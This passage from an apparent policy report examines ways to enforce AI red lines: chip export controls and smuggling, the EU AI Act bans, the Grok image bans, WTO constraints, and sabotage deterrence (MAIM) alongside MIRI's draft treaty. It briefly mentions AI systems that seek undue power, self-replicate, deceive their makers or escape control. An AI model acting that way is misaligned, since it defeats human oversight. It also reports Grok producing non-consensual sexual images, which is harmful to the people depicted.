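Nvidia's H200 is one generation older than its Blackwell chips, which remained banned from export to China. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the unusual conditions on H200 sales. Exports to China could not exceed half of what Nvidia sold for use in the United States, an independent laboratory had to test the chips on American soil, and the US government collected a 25% tariff as they passed through. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials concluded that selling an older chip could slow China's efforts to develop its own.

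Beijing was less keen to buy chips than Washington had expected. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reported that by May 2026 ten Chinese firms had permission to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but held back after guidance from their government. Chinese officials reportedly worried that chips that had passed through American hands might contain hidden vulnerabilities. The United States licensed nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, yet in November around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending in October, but said on 17 November that it had stopped selling them, without giving a reason.

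A day earlier the Commerce Department had published the rule on use abroad. Until then the controls depended mostly on where a chip went, so a Chinese company could rent time on Nvidia chips in Malaysia. Now exporters need a licence to supply any data centre, anywhere, that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this threshold at about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the buyer belongs to an American company. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that data centres already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, while others must ask Washington before they start serving such customers.

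Congress may soon make reversals harder. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. One would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Another would require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad, and the third would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

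### How many chips get through?

In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips, according to The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*. Taiwanese prosecutors had already charged a group that included an Nvidia employee with smuggling the company's systems into China.

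The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation for diverting chips, changed opinion in Washington. *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, a New York Times investigation published in The Business Times, found that more than $800 million of equipment containing Nvidia chips reached Megaspeed within eight months, although Nvidia said it had put the company on a block list. Only about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees worked on export compliance. Reuters separately found that Megaspeed had recorded $13.3 billion in contracts for restricted hardware, some involving a subsidiary of China's Alibaba. But Mint's *Inside Megaspeed's $13.3 billion AI deals* notes that the contract documents do not prove that any hardware reached China or that Chinese companies used it remotely. Megaspeed says it follows the law.

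The largest estimate comes from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, where Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. Part of their argument rests on trade statistics. China records the country where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it sent them, and China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending. Some gap is normal, and ordinary servers pass through third countries too, but Nanos and his colleagues reply that servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, a price only AI machines command. This makes large-scale smuggling likely, though the total depends on private data outsiders cannot check.

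Renting computing power overseas may have mattered more than smuggling chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power and smuggled chips 7%, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*.

Even with leakage on this scale, a government trying to stay ahead of a rival gains something from every chip it withholds. But if the controls are meant to enforce a limit on training, they fail if one forbidden run succeeds. At the 1.4 kilowatts per chip used earlier for State C, 1.5 gigawatts would power about a million H100s. Smugglers would need to bring in only 25,000, one-fortieth of what SemiAnalysis estimates, to reach the invented limit of 10²⁶ operations in about four months.

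### Chinese chips and Chinese retaliation

Controls also give the target a reason to do without the supplier. Since 2022 Chinese firms, led by Huawei, have worked harder on their own AI processors. These still lag behind Nvidia's and use more electricity for the same work, but Tom's Hardware found that engineers increasingly regard Huawei's as good enough for commercial use. Chinese start-ups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have released models that compete with American ones. It is unclear how much Chinese chips contributed to these models, because an analyst at the research firm Omdia says that Chinese developers were still training on the best Nvidia hardware. Michael Kratsios of the White House said that Moonshot had used such Nvidia chips in Thailand.

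Opponents of export controls argue that the controls give Huawei a protected home market to grow in. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* calls this the strongest argument against the hawks. It lost some force in 2026, when Beijing held up H200 imports that Washington had allowed. Beijing wanted to reduce dependence on American technology, so Huawei would have been protected either way. China's chipmakers also need foreign equipment, and controls on that equipment slow them down regardless of Nvidia's sales. Still, each year of restrictions probably increases China's own capacity and reduces American leverage.

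China can also withhold materials. In December 2024, it responded to wider US chip controls by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and military equipment. China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium. In September 2025, the United States extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and the next month China imposed broad controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. Both governments then shelved those measures as part of a trade truce, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

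The rule of November 2026 has so far drawn a milder response. According to Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026), China's commerce ministry accused Washington of "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and promised countermeasures. A week later it extended its suspension of the minerals ban until 10 January 2027, when the rest of the truce also ends. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told Bloomberg that Beijing kept a "re-escalation switch" in case the next American step went further. A coalition that used chips to enforce a red line against China should expect China to re-escalate, targeting the members that depend most on its minerals.

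### Can controls built for rivalry serve a shared red line?

The controls still set no limit that China could comply with to get them lifted. Trump told Fox News in November that he might allow Blackwell sales in two or three years, when the chips are no longer the most advanced. That schedule depends on the American lead, not on how Chinese laboratories behave. The November rule was not a response to a dangerous Chinese model either. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, said in VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* that the Nvidia scandal had driven it. Huang had resigned days earlier after admitting an affair with a former Megaspeed executive, and he returned as chief executive after 11 days.

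The thresholds also don't match any plausible danger line. At the November rule's limit of about 750 H100s, a Chinese company would need more than ten years to carry out 10²⁶ operations. A limit that low restricts Chinese computing in general, most of which is harmless. American companies face no comparable cap at home or abroad, and the US government sold exceptions in return for a 25% tariff. Governments that already suspect that red lines are a cover for competition will find plenty of evidence in these policies.

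A better argument for the controls is that if fewer developers can train the most powerful models, fewer governments have to agree before a limit on development works. That would help if the leading country then accepted the limit, but the Trump administration opposes international regulation of AI. The controls also make diplomacy harder. Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told CNA that the smuggling scandal had probably reduced the chance of talks on AI safety, because China sees infighting in Washington and does not know whom to talk to.

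The administrative system behind export controls could still be useful. Exporters must now find out who uses a foreign data centre and how much computing power each customer gets, which is close to what an inspector of State C would need to know. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. The United States has also threatened import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion, much like the players in the norms game who punish leniency. A coalition could use these measures to enforce a red line by publishing a training limit, applying it to its own companies, and promising export licences to any country whose laboratories let testers verify compliance.

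That bargain could work only against State C, which needs thousands of the best chips. The drone that hit Zaporizhzhia carried a small Nvidia computer, which reached Russia despite Western sanctions. State B might run its launch system on hardware it already owns.

### What the European Union forbids

Market rules can reach uses of AI that need little computing power. Article 5 of the EU AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans certain practices outright. They include:

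- techniques that manipulate people, or exploit their age, disability or poverty, in ways likely to cause significant harm;
- social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated ill-treatment;
- predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile of their personality;
- building facial recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras;
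- inferring emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons;
- using biometric data to infer someone's race, politics, religion or sexual orientation;
- live facial recognition by police in public places, except in listed cases such as a search for a kidnapping victim.

The EU AI Act applies to any provider that sells or supplies an AI system in the Union, wherever the company is based. It also covers foreign providers and users of a system if people in the Union use the system's output. A breach of Article 5 can cost up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. So a Chinese or American company with no European office can owe a fine based on its worldwide sales.

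But the Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it bans neither State A's drones nor State B's launch system, even within the Union. Each member state enforces Article 5 through its own authorities, and many governments missed the August 2025 deadline for naming them. No authority appears to have announced a fine for a forbidden practice so far.

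Older privacy law gives some idea of how such fines might work. Clearview AI, an American company, built a facial recognition database from billions of online photographs. France, Italy and Greece each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview said that it had no place of business or customers in the Union and that European law did not apply to it. France imposed a further penalty because the company had ignored its first decision. OpenAI, unlike Clearview, had European users it wanted to keep, and it changed its service after Italy's privacy regulator acted against ChatGPT in 2023. It withdrew ChatGPT from Italy, then restored it four weeks later with age checks and a way for Europeans to object to the use of their data in training.

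### The Grok bans

In January 2026, governments tested market exclusion on a much clearer case of wrongdoing. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had begun producing thousands of sexualised images an hour of real people, including children, without their consent. Users of Musk's social network X uploaded photographs of people and told Grok to undress them.

On 10 January, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok, and Malaysia followed a day later. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* (2026) lists the slower tools other governments used. Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation, French police raided X's offices in Paris, India demanded compliance reports, and Brazil's prosecutors gave X five days to stop. The European Commission ordered X to preserve its documents, and California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist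 letter.

On 14 January X said it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes. It would block users from generating such images only where they were illegal. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, and Indonesia did so on 1 February on condition that X kept its written promises. Reuters reporters who tested Grok around then could still obtain sexualised images, even after telling it that the people shown had not agreed.

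The Just Security essay is a little too harsh in concluding that nobody effectively stopped Grok and that xAI did the minimum each country required. X restricted photo editing beyond the countries that had blocked Grok. No one can isolate the effect of Indonesia's ban, because X was also under pressure from Britain, the European Union and California, which mattered far more to its business. The ban, in one medium-sized market, seems to have helped mostly by making the problem urgent for other governments.

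The affair also led the European Union to change its rules. After fifty-seven members of the European Parliament called for a ban on "nudification" tools, the Union extended Article 5 to AI systems that create intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material, with effect from 2 December 2026. The campaign had an advantage that most AI red lines lack, because almost every country already condemned sexual images of children. Governments therefore disagreed about methods but not about whether such images were acceptable.

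A chatbot on a company's servers is also easier to keep out of a market than a model that anyone can download. If State C's laboratory published its forbidden model, a market ban could stop companies from selling services based on it, but it could not stop people from running copies.

### Making market access conditional

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), whose Beijing statement called for a red line against self-replicating systems, also proposed using markets more systematically. Its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets four other red lines, against AI systems that seek undue power, help design weapons of mass destruction, carry out damaging cyberattacks on their own, or deceive their makers about any of these abilities. Under the proposal, each government would require registration of large training runs and impose matching rules at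 home. A country's access to global markets would depend on whether an international audit found that its rules met the shared standard.

The condition applies to a country's laws, not to a product. A laboratory with a safe model would lose its foreign customers if its government refused to regulate other laboratories. This gives companies a reason to lobby for regulation, and nobody has to prove that a particular model is dangerous. But no body exists to audit whether countries meet the condition.

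World Trade Organization rules make such a scheme difficult. Members normally must treat similar goods from all other members alike and may not simply ban imports. They have made comparable commitments for many services. Excluding State C's products because of its laws discriminates by origin, but members can plead exceptions, including those for measures necessary to protect public morals or human life.

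The most useful precedent is the WTO dispute over a United States ban on shrimp from countries that did not require their fishing boats to protect sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that a country may sometimes make access to its market depend on another government's policies. But it ruled against the United States because it had insisted on essentially its own programme and had negotiated seriously with some countries but not others. In 2001 the Appellate Body upheld a revised version that accepted programmes of comparable effectiveness. A coalition enforcing AI red lines would likewise have to offer talks to every exporting country and recognise different laws that achieved the same result.

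Governments might prefer to plead national security. The United States argues that each state judges its own security interests, but a WTO panel ruled in 2019 that panels can check whether a war or other emergency in international relations exists. China filed a complaint against the American chip controls in December 2022, and no panel has ruled on it. Since 2019 the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals, because the United States blocked new appointments. A state that loses a case can therefore appeal and leave the dispute unresolved, which helps shield both a coalition's scheme and any retaliation against it from legal defeat.

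States can avoid much of this by agreeing in advance. Under the Kimberley Process, launched in 2003, member governments certify that rough diamonds did not finance rebel groups and trade them only with one another, under a WTO waiver. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that stayed outside, and eventually every country joined. But those chemicals had substitutes, and the largest producers supported the treaty. An AI agreement without the United States or China would have to exclude one of the two main suppliers, and many members depend on them too heavily to do that.

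### When a supplier draws the line

Companies can also refuse to let their own government use their technology for certain purposes. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current models were not reliable enough to choose targets without a person. The Pentagon insisted on the right to use any technology it buys for every lawful purpose. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) adds that a Pentagon memo in January had apparently dropped the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

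On 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had previously reserved for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). He also told military contractors to cut commercial ties with Anthropic. The Pentagon quickly signed a deal with OpenAI that allowed "any lawful use", although OpenAI said its contract still ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons.

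Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled on 27 August that the designation was "illegal and baseless". She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public and had given the company no chance to respond. Her order left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

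The appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September by two votes to one. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) explains that the law in Lin's case deals with adversaries who might sabotage a system, while the law the appeals court applied covers "any person" able to deny, disrupt or manipulate it. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered necessary. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges did not doubt the company's good intentions but held that the label depended on "what Anthropic does, not why". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, saying the majority had stretched the word "manipulate". Anthropic is considering a further appeal. For now the Pentagon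 can keep Claude out of its own work and the work contractors do for it, but the ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the government.

The decision makes it riskier for any American company to build a red line into a product it sells to the military, since the safeguard can justify excluding the company. It also weakens Washington's standing to accuse State A, because the government punished a supplier for the same limit that Washington would be enforcing.

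Anthropic's refusal did not deprive the Pentagon of advanced AI, because a competitor was ready to sell. Google's experience was similar. After about 4,000 of its employees protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, Google let the contract lapse and promised not to work on AI for weapons. Other contractors continued the project, and Google dropped the promise in early 2025, according to BOOM's *Anthropic–Pentagon Dispute*. A refusal by ASML or TSMC would be far harder to get around, but both companies need their governments' permission to export and have little freedom to choose their own red lines.

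## Would sabotage or strikes stop a forbidden AI project?

Export controls can slow a rival's AI industry without stopping a particular forbidden training run. A government that fears such a run might try to disable the project by secret sabotage or force. Three well-known figures in American technology argued in 2025 that the threat of such attacks could keep the peace between the United States and China.

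### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) claim that if a state makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals will sabotage it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They think the leading AI powers are already in this position and that no treaty is needed for it to take effect.

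Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that rival states have a reason to act before a superintelligence project is finished, however careful the developer is. If the developer loses control of the system, every state is in danger, and if it keeps control, it may gain weapons that leave its rivals at its mercy. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the most likely route to such a lead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person. Even if that sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of research would take a year.

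MAIM assumes that rivals can see a forbidden project coming, that they can disable it with consequences they are willing to accept, and that the developer believes they would do so. Hendrycks and colleagues think the first two conditions hold today. Training the largest models takes enormous data centres, and nobody can currently defend an above-ground building from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal staff could still sabotage it.

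They describe an escalation ladder, which the table summarises. The dangers in the last column are not part of their ladder.

| Step | Purpose | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Find out how far a rival's project has advanced | The same access could be used to steal the model |
| Covert sabotage | Slow the project without admitting it | The rival may not recognise it as a warning |
| Overt cyberattack | Visibly disrupt a data centre or its power supply | Retaliation |
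| Physical strike | Destroy the data centre or its power supply | Deaths, and possibly war |
| Broader hostilities | Threaten targets unrelated to AI | War between nuclear powers |

Hendrycks and his co-authors expect physical strikes to be unnecessary. They want governments to explain the ladder to each other in advance, build large data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union similarly limited their missile defences so that each would stay vulnerable to the other. Inspections would help governments tell a threatening project from an ordinary online service. The standoff would later give way to slow development of superintelligence under international supervision.

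The three men deny advocating attacks and compare their work to analysing nuclear deterrence. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, the AI policy researchers Wildeford and Delaney reply that it is unclear whether MAIM is a forecast or a recommendation. The difference matters because sabotage and chip controls enforce a red line only if the target knows the limit and can end them by respecting it.

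### Where would the line be?

The clearest line Hendrycks has offered is thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that this line comes too late and that outsiders could not see it. MIRI, an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published the piece, but Abecassis was writing for himself. Developers hand over research to AI systems little by little, so no single step looks like a violation. A model that improves at programming in general also improves at AI research, and developers themselves cannot predict by how much. Once a fleet of automated researchers is running, rivals may have very little time to respond.

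Inspections might help, but Abecassis finds the argument for them circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade a rival to admit inspectors. But without inspectors, a state cannot tell when the rival has crossed the line, so it cannot make a precise threat. It would have to threaten something else, and the rival would probably treat that as blackmail.

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes mistakes that poor information could cause. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, take it for a superintelligence project and attack. Or it might count chips carefully and miss a new algorithm. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost much less than its American competitors, and senior officials in Washington said it had surprised them. If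 each side fears missing a breakthrough and knows the other does too, both have a reason to attack early.

Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja answered his critics in AI Frontiers in September 2025, arguing that deterrence can work without exact lines. Courts enforce laws that require people to behave "reasonably". American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without defining the threshold, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. They add that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, and that mild sabotage early on would show a rival where the line is.

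A vague threat can deter an obvious act, such as causing a national blackout, but a forbidden training run may look much like the permitted one before it. Vagueness also does more harm to a red line than to a deterrent, because a state can fear a limit that nobody has spelled out but cannot comply with it.

### Stopping a project or slowing it

Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, doubts that the threat is credible at all. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. The number of targets matters less if the aim is to stop one training run in one known building, unless the developer can resume that run at another site. Wildeford and Delaney expect that a determined government could rebuild, move the work, spread it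 over many sites or put it somewhere hard to strike.

Sabotage has a modest record too. In his essay for MIRI, Abecassis estimates that Stuxnet affected only about 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. AI developers watch their training runs closely and can return to an earlier saved version. In tabletop exercises he knows of, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but both sides continued more slowly. He has not seen a scenario in which sabotage or even missile strikes halted AI development, though he admits the sample is small.

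Some invented numbers show why delay may not be enough to deter. Suppose a government values superintelligence at 100, the project costs 10, and rivals manage to destroy it with probability *p*. The expected gain from trying is:

(1 − *p*) × 100 − 10

The government can expect a gain until *p*, the chance that sabotage succeeds, passes 0.9. At 0.6, it still expects to gain 30. To cancel that, its rivals would have to add a punishment worth 50 each time sabotage succeeds, since 0.6 × 50 = 30, and aim it at something other than the project. Abecassis considers punishing a country much more dangerous than blocking a project. He also sees some hope in leaders' caution, because they may refuse to gamble a vast investment even when the odds favour it.

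Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, had similarly argued that the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason not to try, since it loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja reply in AI Frontiers that the threat is still useful, because the developer has to spend money on protection instead of research, may choose less alarming methods, and reveals its intentions if it fortifies its data centres and refuses to talk. They also do not believe that any state would press on at all costs.

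Hendrycks and Khoja argue persuasively that sabotage or strikes could slow a project down, but the delay would uphold a limit on training only if governments used the time to agree on inspections. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. In that case, the strikes caused a delay that nobody can measure and led to inspectors losing access to the enrichment sites.

### Escalation between nuclear powers

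MAIM borrows its name from Mutual Assured Destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could destroy enough of the other's nuclear weapons to escape retaliation. Mazarr objects that MAIM depends on striking first, whereas peace in the Cold War rested on the futility of doing so. In an earlier critique, Mazarr, Rehman and Mueller warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

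Rivals can also deter the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney point out that America's 2018 review of its nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war. If Washington expects that, the threat of sabotage gives it no reason to stop its AI project. Wildeford and Delaney add that governments currently see training a model as normal business and firing missiles at a data centre as an outrage. For MAIM to work, those attitudes would almost have to reverse.

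Hendrycks and Khoja expect them to change, since Mutual Assured Destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They say critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. They also argue that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, or even on anyone knowing who carried out the sabotage, because a developer who expects sabotage from somewhere is already deterred.

A government that has prepared and announced attacks in advance will find it easier to carry one out on doubtful evidence, though the race would also be dangerous without MAIM. Even if anonymous sabotage deters, it would do little to show other states which rule was at stake, as was the case with Stuxnet.

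Some RAND researchers would prepare for superintelligence in nearly the opposite way. Mazarr expects it to arrive in many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, so that no state gains total advantage all at once. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to protect themselves by dispersing, concealing and hardening their facilities. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also look to a more resilient AI industry to deter conflict. If no race can be stopped, this is probably the safer policy. However, it would make a limit on training much harder to enforce, since inspectors would struggle to find dispersed and concealed data centres.

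### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their second campaign against Iran, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. The drones caused fires and power cuts, and the buildings suffered further damage while firefighters put out the flames, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. A third Amazon centre, in Bahrain, was also damaged, possibly by a drone strike nearby.

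These attacks were acts of war and did not enforce any AI red line. Iranian state television said the Revolutionary Guards wanted to identify the centres' role in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. There is no public evidence that any armed force was using the centres.

The strikes support the claim that data centres are physically vulnerable, at least to a nearby enemy with cheap drones. They are weaker evidence that an attacker could stop an AI project, because a developer could copy a half-trained model abroad, just as Amazon advised its customers to back up their data in other regions. They are also weak evidence of how the United States or China would react to an attack at home, because Iran was already at war.

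People in the Emirates immediately lost access to many banking and food delivery apps, and Amazon's services there were still disrupted ten days after the first strikes. Building data centres in remote places, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, would protect people living nearby from an explosion but would not prevent outages for those who depend on the servers.

The law of armed conflict would also restrict a strike on State C, whether or not the attacker had a right to use force. An attacker may target an object only if the object contributes effectively to military action and damaging it brings a definite military advantage. The prevailing view is that an attacker in doubt must treat the object as civilian. Just Security explains that a data centre does not qualify as a target merely because it once trained a military AI system that is now in use elsewhere. A commercial laboratory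 that trains a forbidden model with no military purpose might not be a lawful target at any stage.

Many data centres serve both armed forces and civilians. The United States and Israel regard such a building as a single military target. The Red Cross holds that an attacker must still weigh the harm to the building's civilian parts, such as servers that run only banking apps.

### A draft treaty that permits attacks

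Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a voluntary halt to AI development would not work, because nobody could verify it and states would break it without a threat of force. In late 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI published a draft agreement that tries to provide both verification and a threat of force. It sets limits on chips and computation, which Abecassis thinks outsiders can monitor.

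The United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Members would also ban research into better general-purpose AI, because new algorithms would otherwise let developers build dangerous models below the limit.

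The limit is strict, at about a quarter of the computation that DeepSeek's R1 took. It is also a hundredth of the hypothetical limit given earlier for State C, so a violator could reach it with only 250 chips of the same speed running for 116 days. Those chips would draw about 350 kilowatts, roughly as much as 250 American homes. Sixteen chips would need about five years, which explains the cap on unmonitored clusters.

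A member that suspects another of cheating can demand an explanation, which is due within five days. The Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, can then require more monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions". Under Article XII, these include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military attacks on AI hardware. Members can take these actions without waiting for the Council's recommendation.

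Article XII requires "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is conducting forbidden work aimed at superintelligence, or imminently intends to. It does not define the term, and it leaves the judgment solely to the state that wants to attack. The United States would have said in 2003 that its evidence about Iraq was credible. Intent is even harder to prove than work already under way.

Members should take Protective Actions only as a last resort, after trying measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. They may skip these steps in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", and Article XII opens by stressing how fast superintelligence could develop. A government that believes this will see almost every case as an emergency.

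The attacker must publish a statement that explains the purpose of the action, identifies the activities and assets it targets, and promises to stop once stated conditions are met. This is the best safeguard in the draft because it tells the target how to end the attack, which MAIM leaves to private signals. However, the attacker does not have to publish its evidence and may postpone the statement for as long as security requires, so a covert saboteur could delay it for years.

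Afterwards the Executive Council reviews whether the action was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted. If it was not, the Council can respond as it would to any other violation. The Council must reach consensus to approve a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspect site. If the review also requires consensus, either the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

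The website of If Anyone Builds It, a 2025 book about the danger of superintelligence, carries another version of Article XII. Its rules on evidence, last resort and public statements are essentially the same as those in the paper by Scher and colleagues. But in the website's version, the Executive Council also reports its review to a conference of all the parties, and an international agency, rather than the coalition, certifies that the forbidden work has stopped. Reporting the review to all the parties is better, because smaller members would at least learn what the two great powers had concluded about each other.

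In both versions, members also agree not to treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation or answer it with reprisals. It is hard to imagine either power keeping that promise. If China bombed an American data centre under Article XII, the United States would already have agreed to accept it, unless it judged the attack excessive. Scher and his co-authors acknowledge that no government is ready to sign such an agreement, and propose reaching it in stages.

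### What can the treaty authorise against a state that never joined?

Article XII applies to both members and non-members. For a member, joining the treaty might count as consenting in advance to an attack, much as African Union members have consented to intervention in cases of genocide. Lawyers dispute whether such consent still holds if the government objects when the time comes. Even if it does, Article XII is closer to a licence than to a mandate, because no treaty body has to approve the attack beforehand.

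A non-member has consented to nothing, so the limits do not bind it. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a state's Charter duties, including the ban on force, also override any other agreement it signs. The members' promise not to call an attack aggression would therefore not stop the target from calling it that, defending itself and asking others for help.

The draft relies on self-defence to fill this gap, but that argument stretches the law too far, as an earlier section explained. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the strikes on Iran in June 2025 and the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998 as precedents. The Security Council explicitly authorised none of them. They show that states sometimes act this way, but not that the law permits it. The draft also cites the Council's power to order military action, but Article XII doesn't rely on that power.

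The treaty's members could still put lawful trade pressure on a state outside it, and offer that state security and access to permitted AI if it joined. They could also go to the Security Council, with better prospects than any coalition has today. If the United States and China both wanted a project stopped, only three other countries could veto action against it. A treaty between the two would probably be more useful as a step toward a Security Council mandate than as a substitute for one.

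### Why the threat suits limits on development

Attacks make most sense against something large, slow and hard to replace, and training a frontier model fits that description fairly well. It takes months and uses expensive chips that few companies make, and there may be no finished model to copy until it ends. An attacker that acts in time can prevent the violation, so State C has something to lose before it has done any harm.

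State A's drones are small, cheap and numerous. Its factories can be dispersed, and software that selects targets takes seconds to copy. Each violation is over within moments. State A is already at war, so outsiders who bombed its factories to enforce the red line would be joining the war.

State B is an even worse target. Tampering with its nuclear command network to remove the AI system might convince its leaders that a nuclear attack had begun, creating the danger that the red line exists to prevent.

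Even against State C, the threat may weaken over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, in four years about 300 chips could do the work that takes 25,000 today, and they could fit in an ordinary office building.
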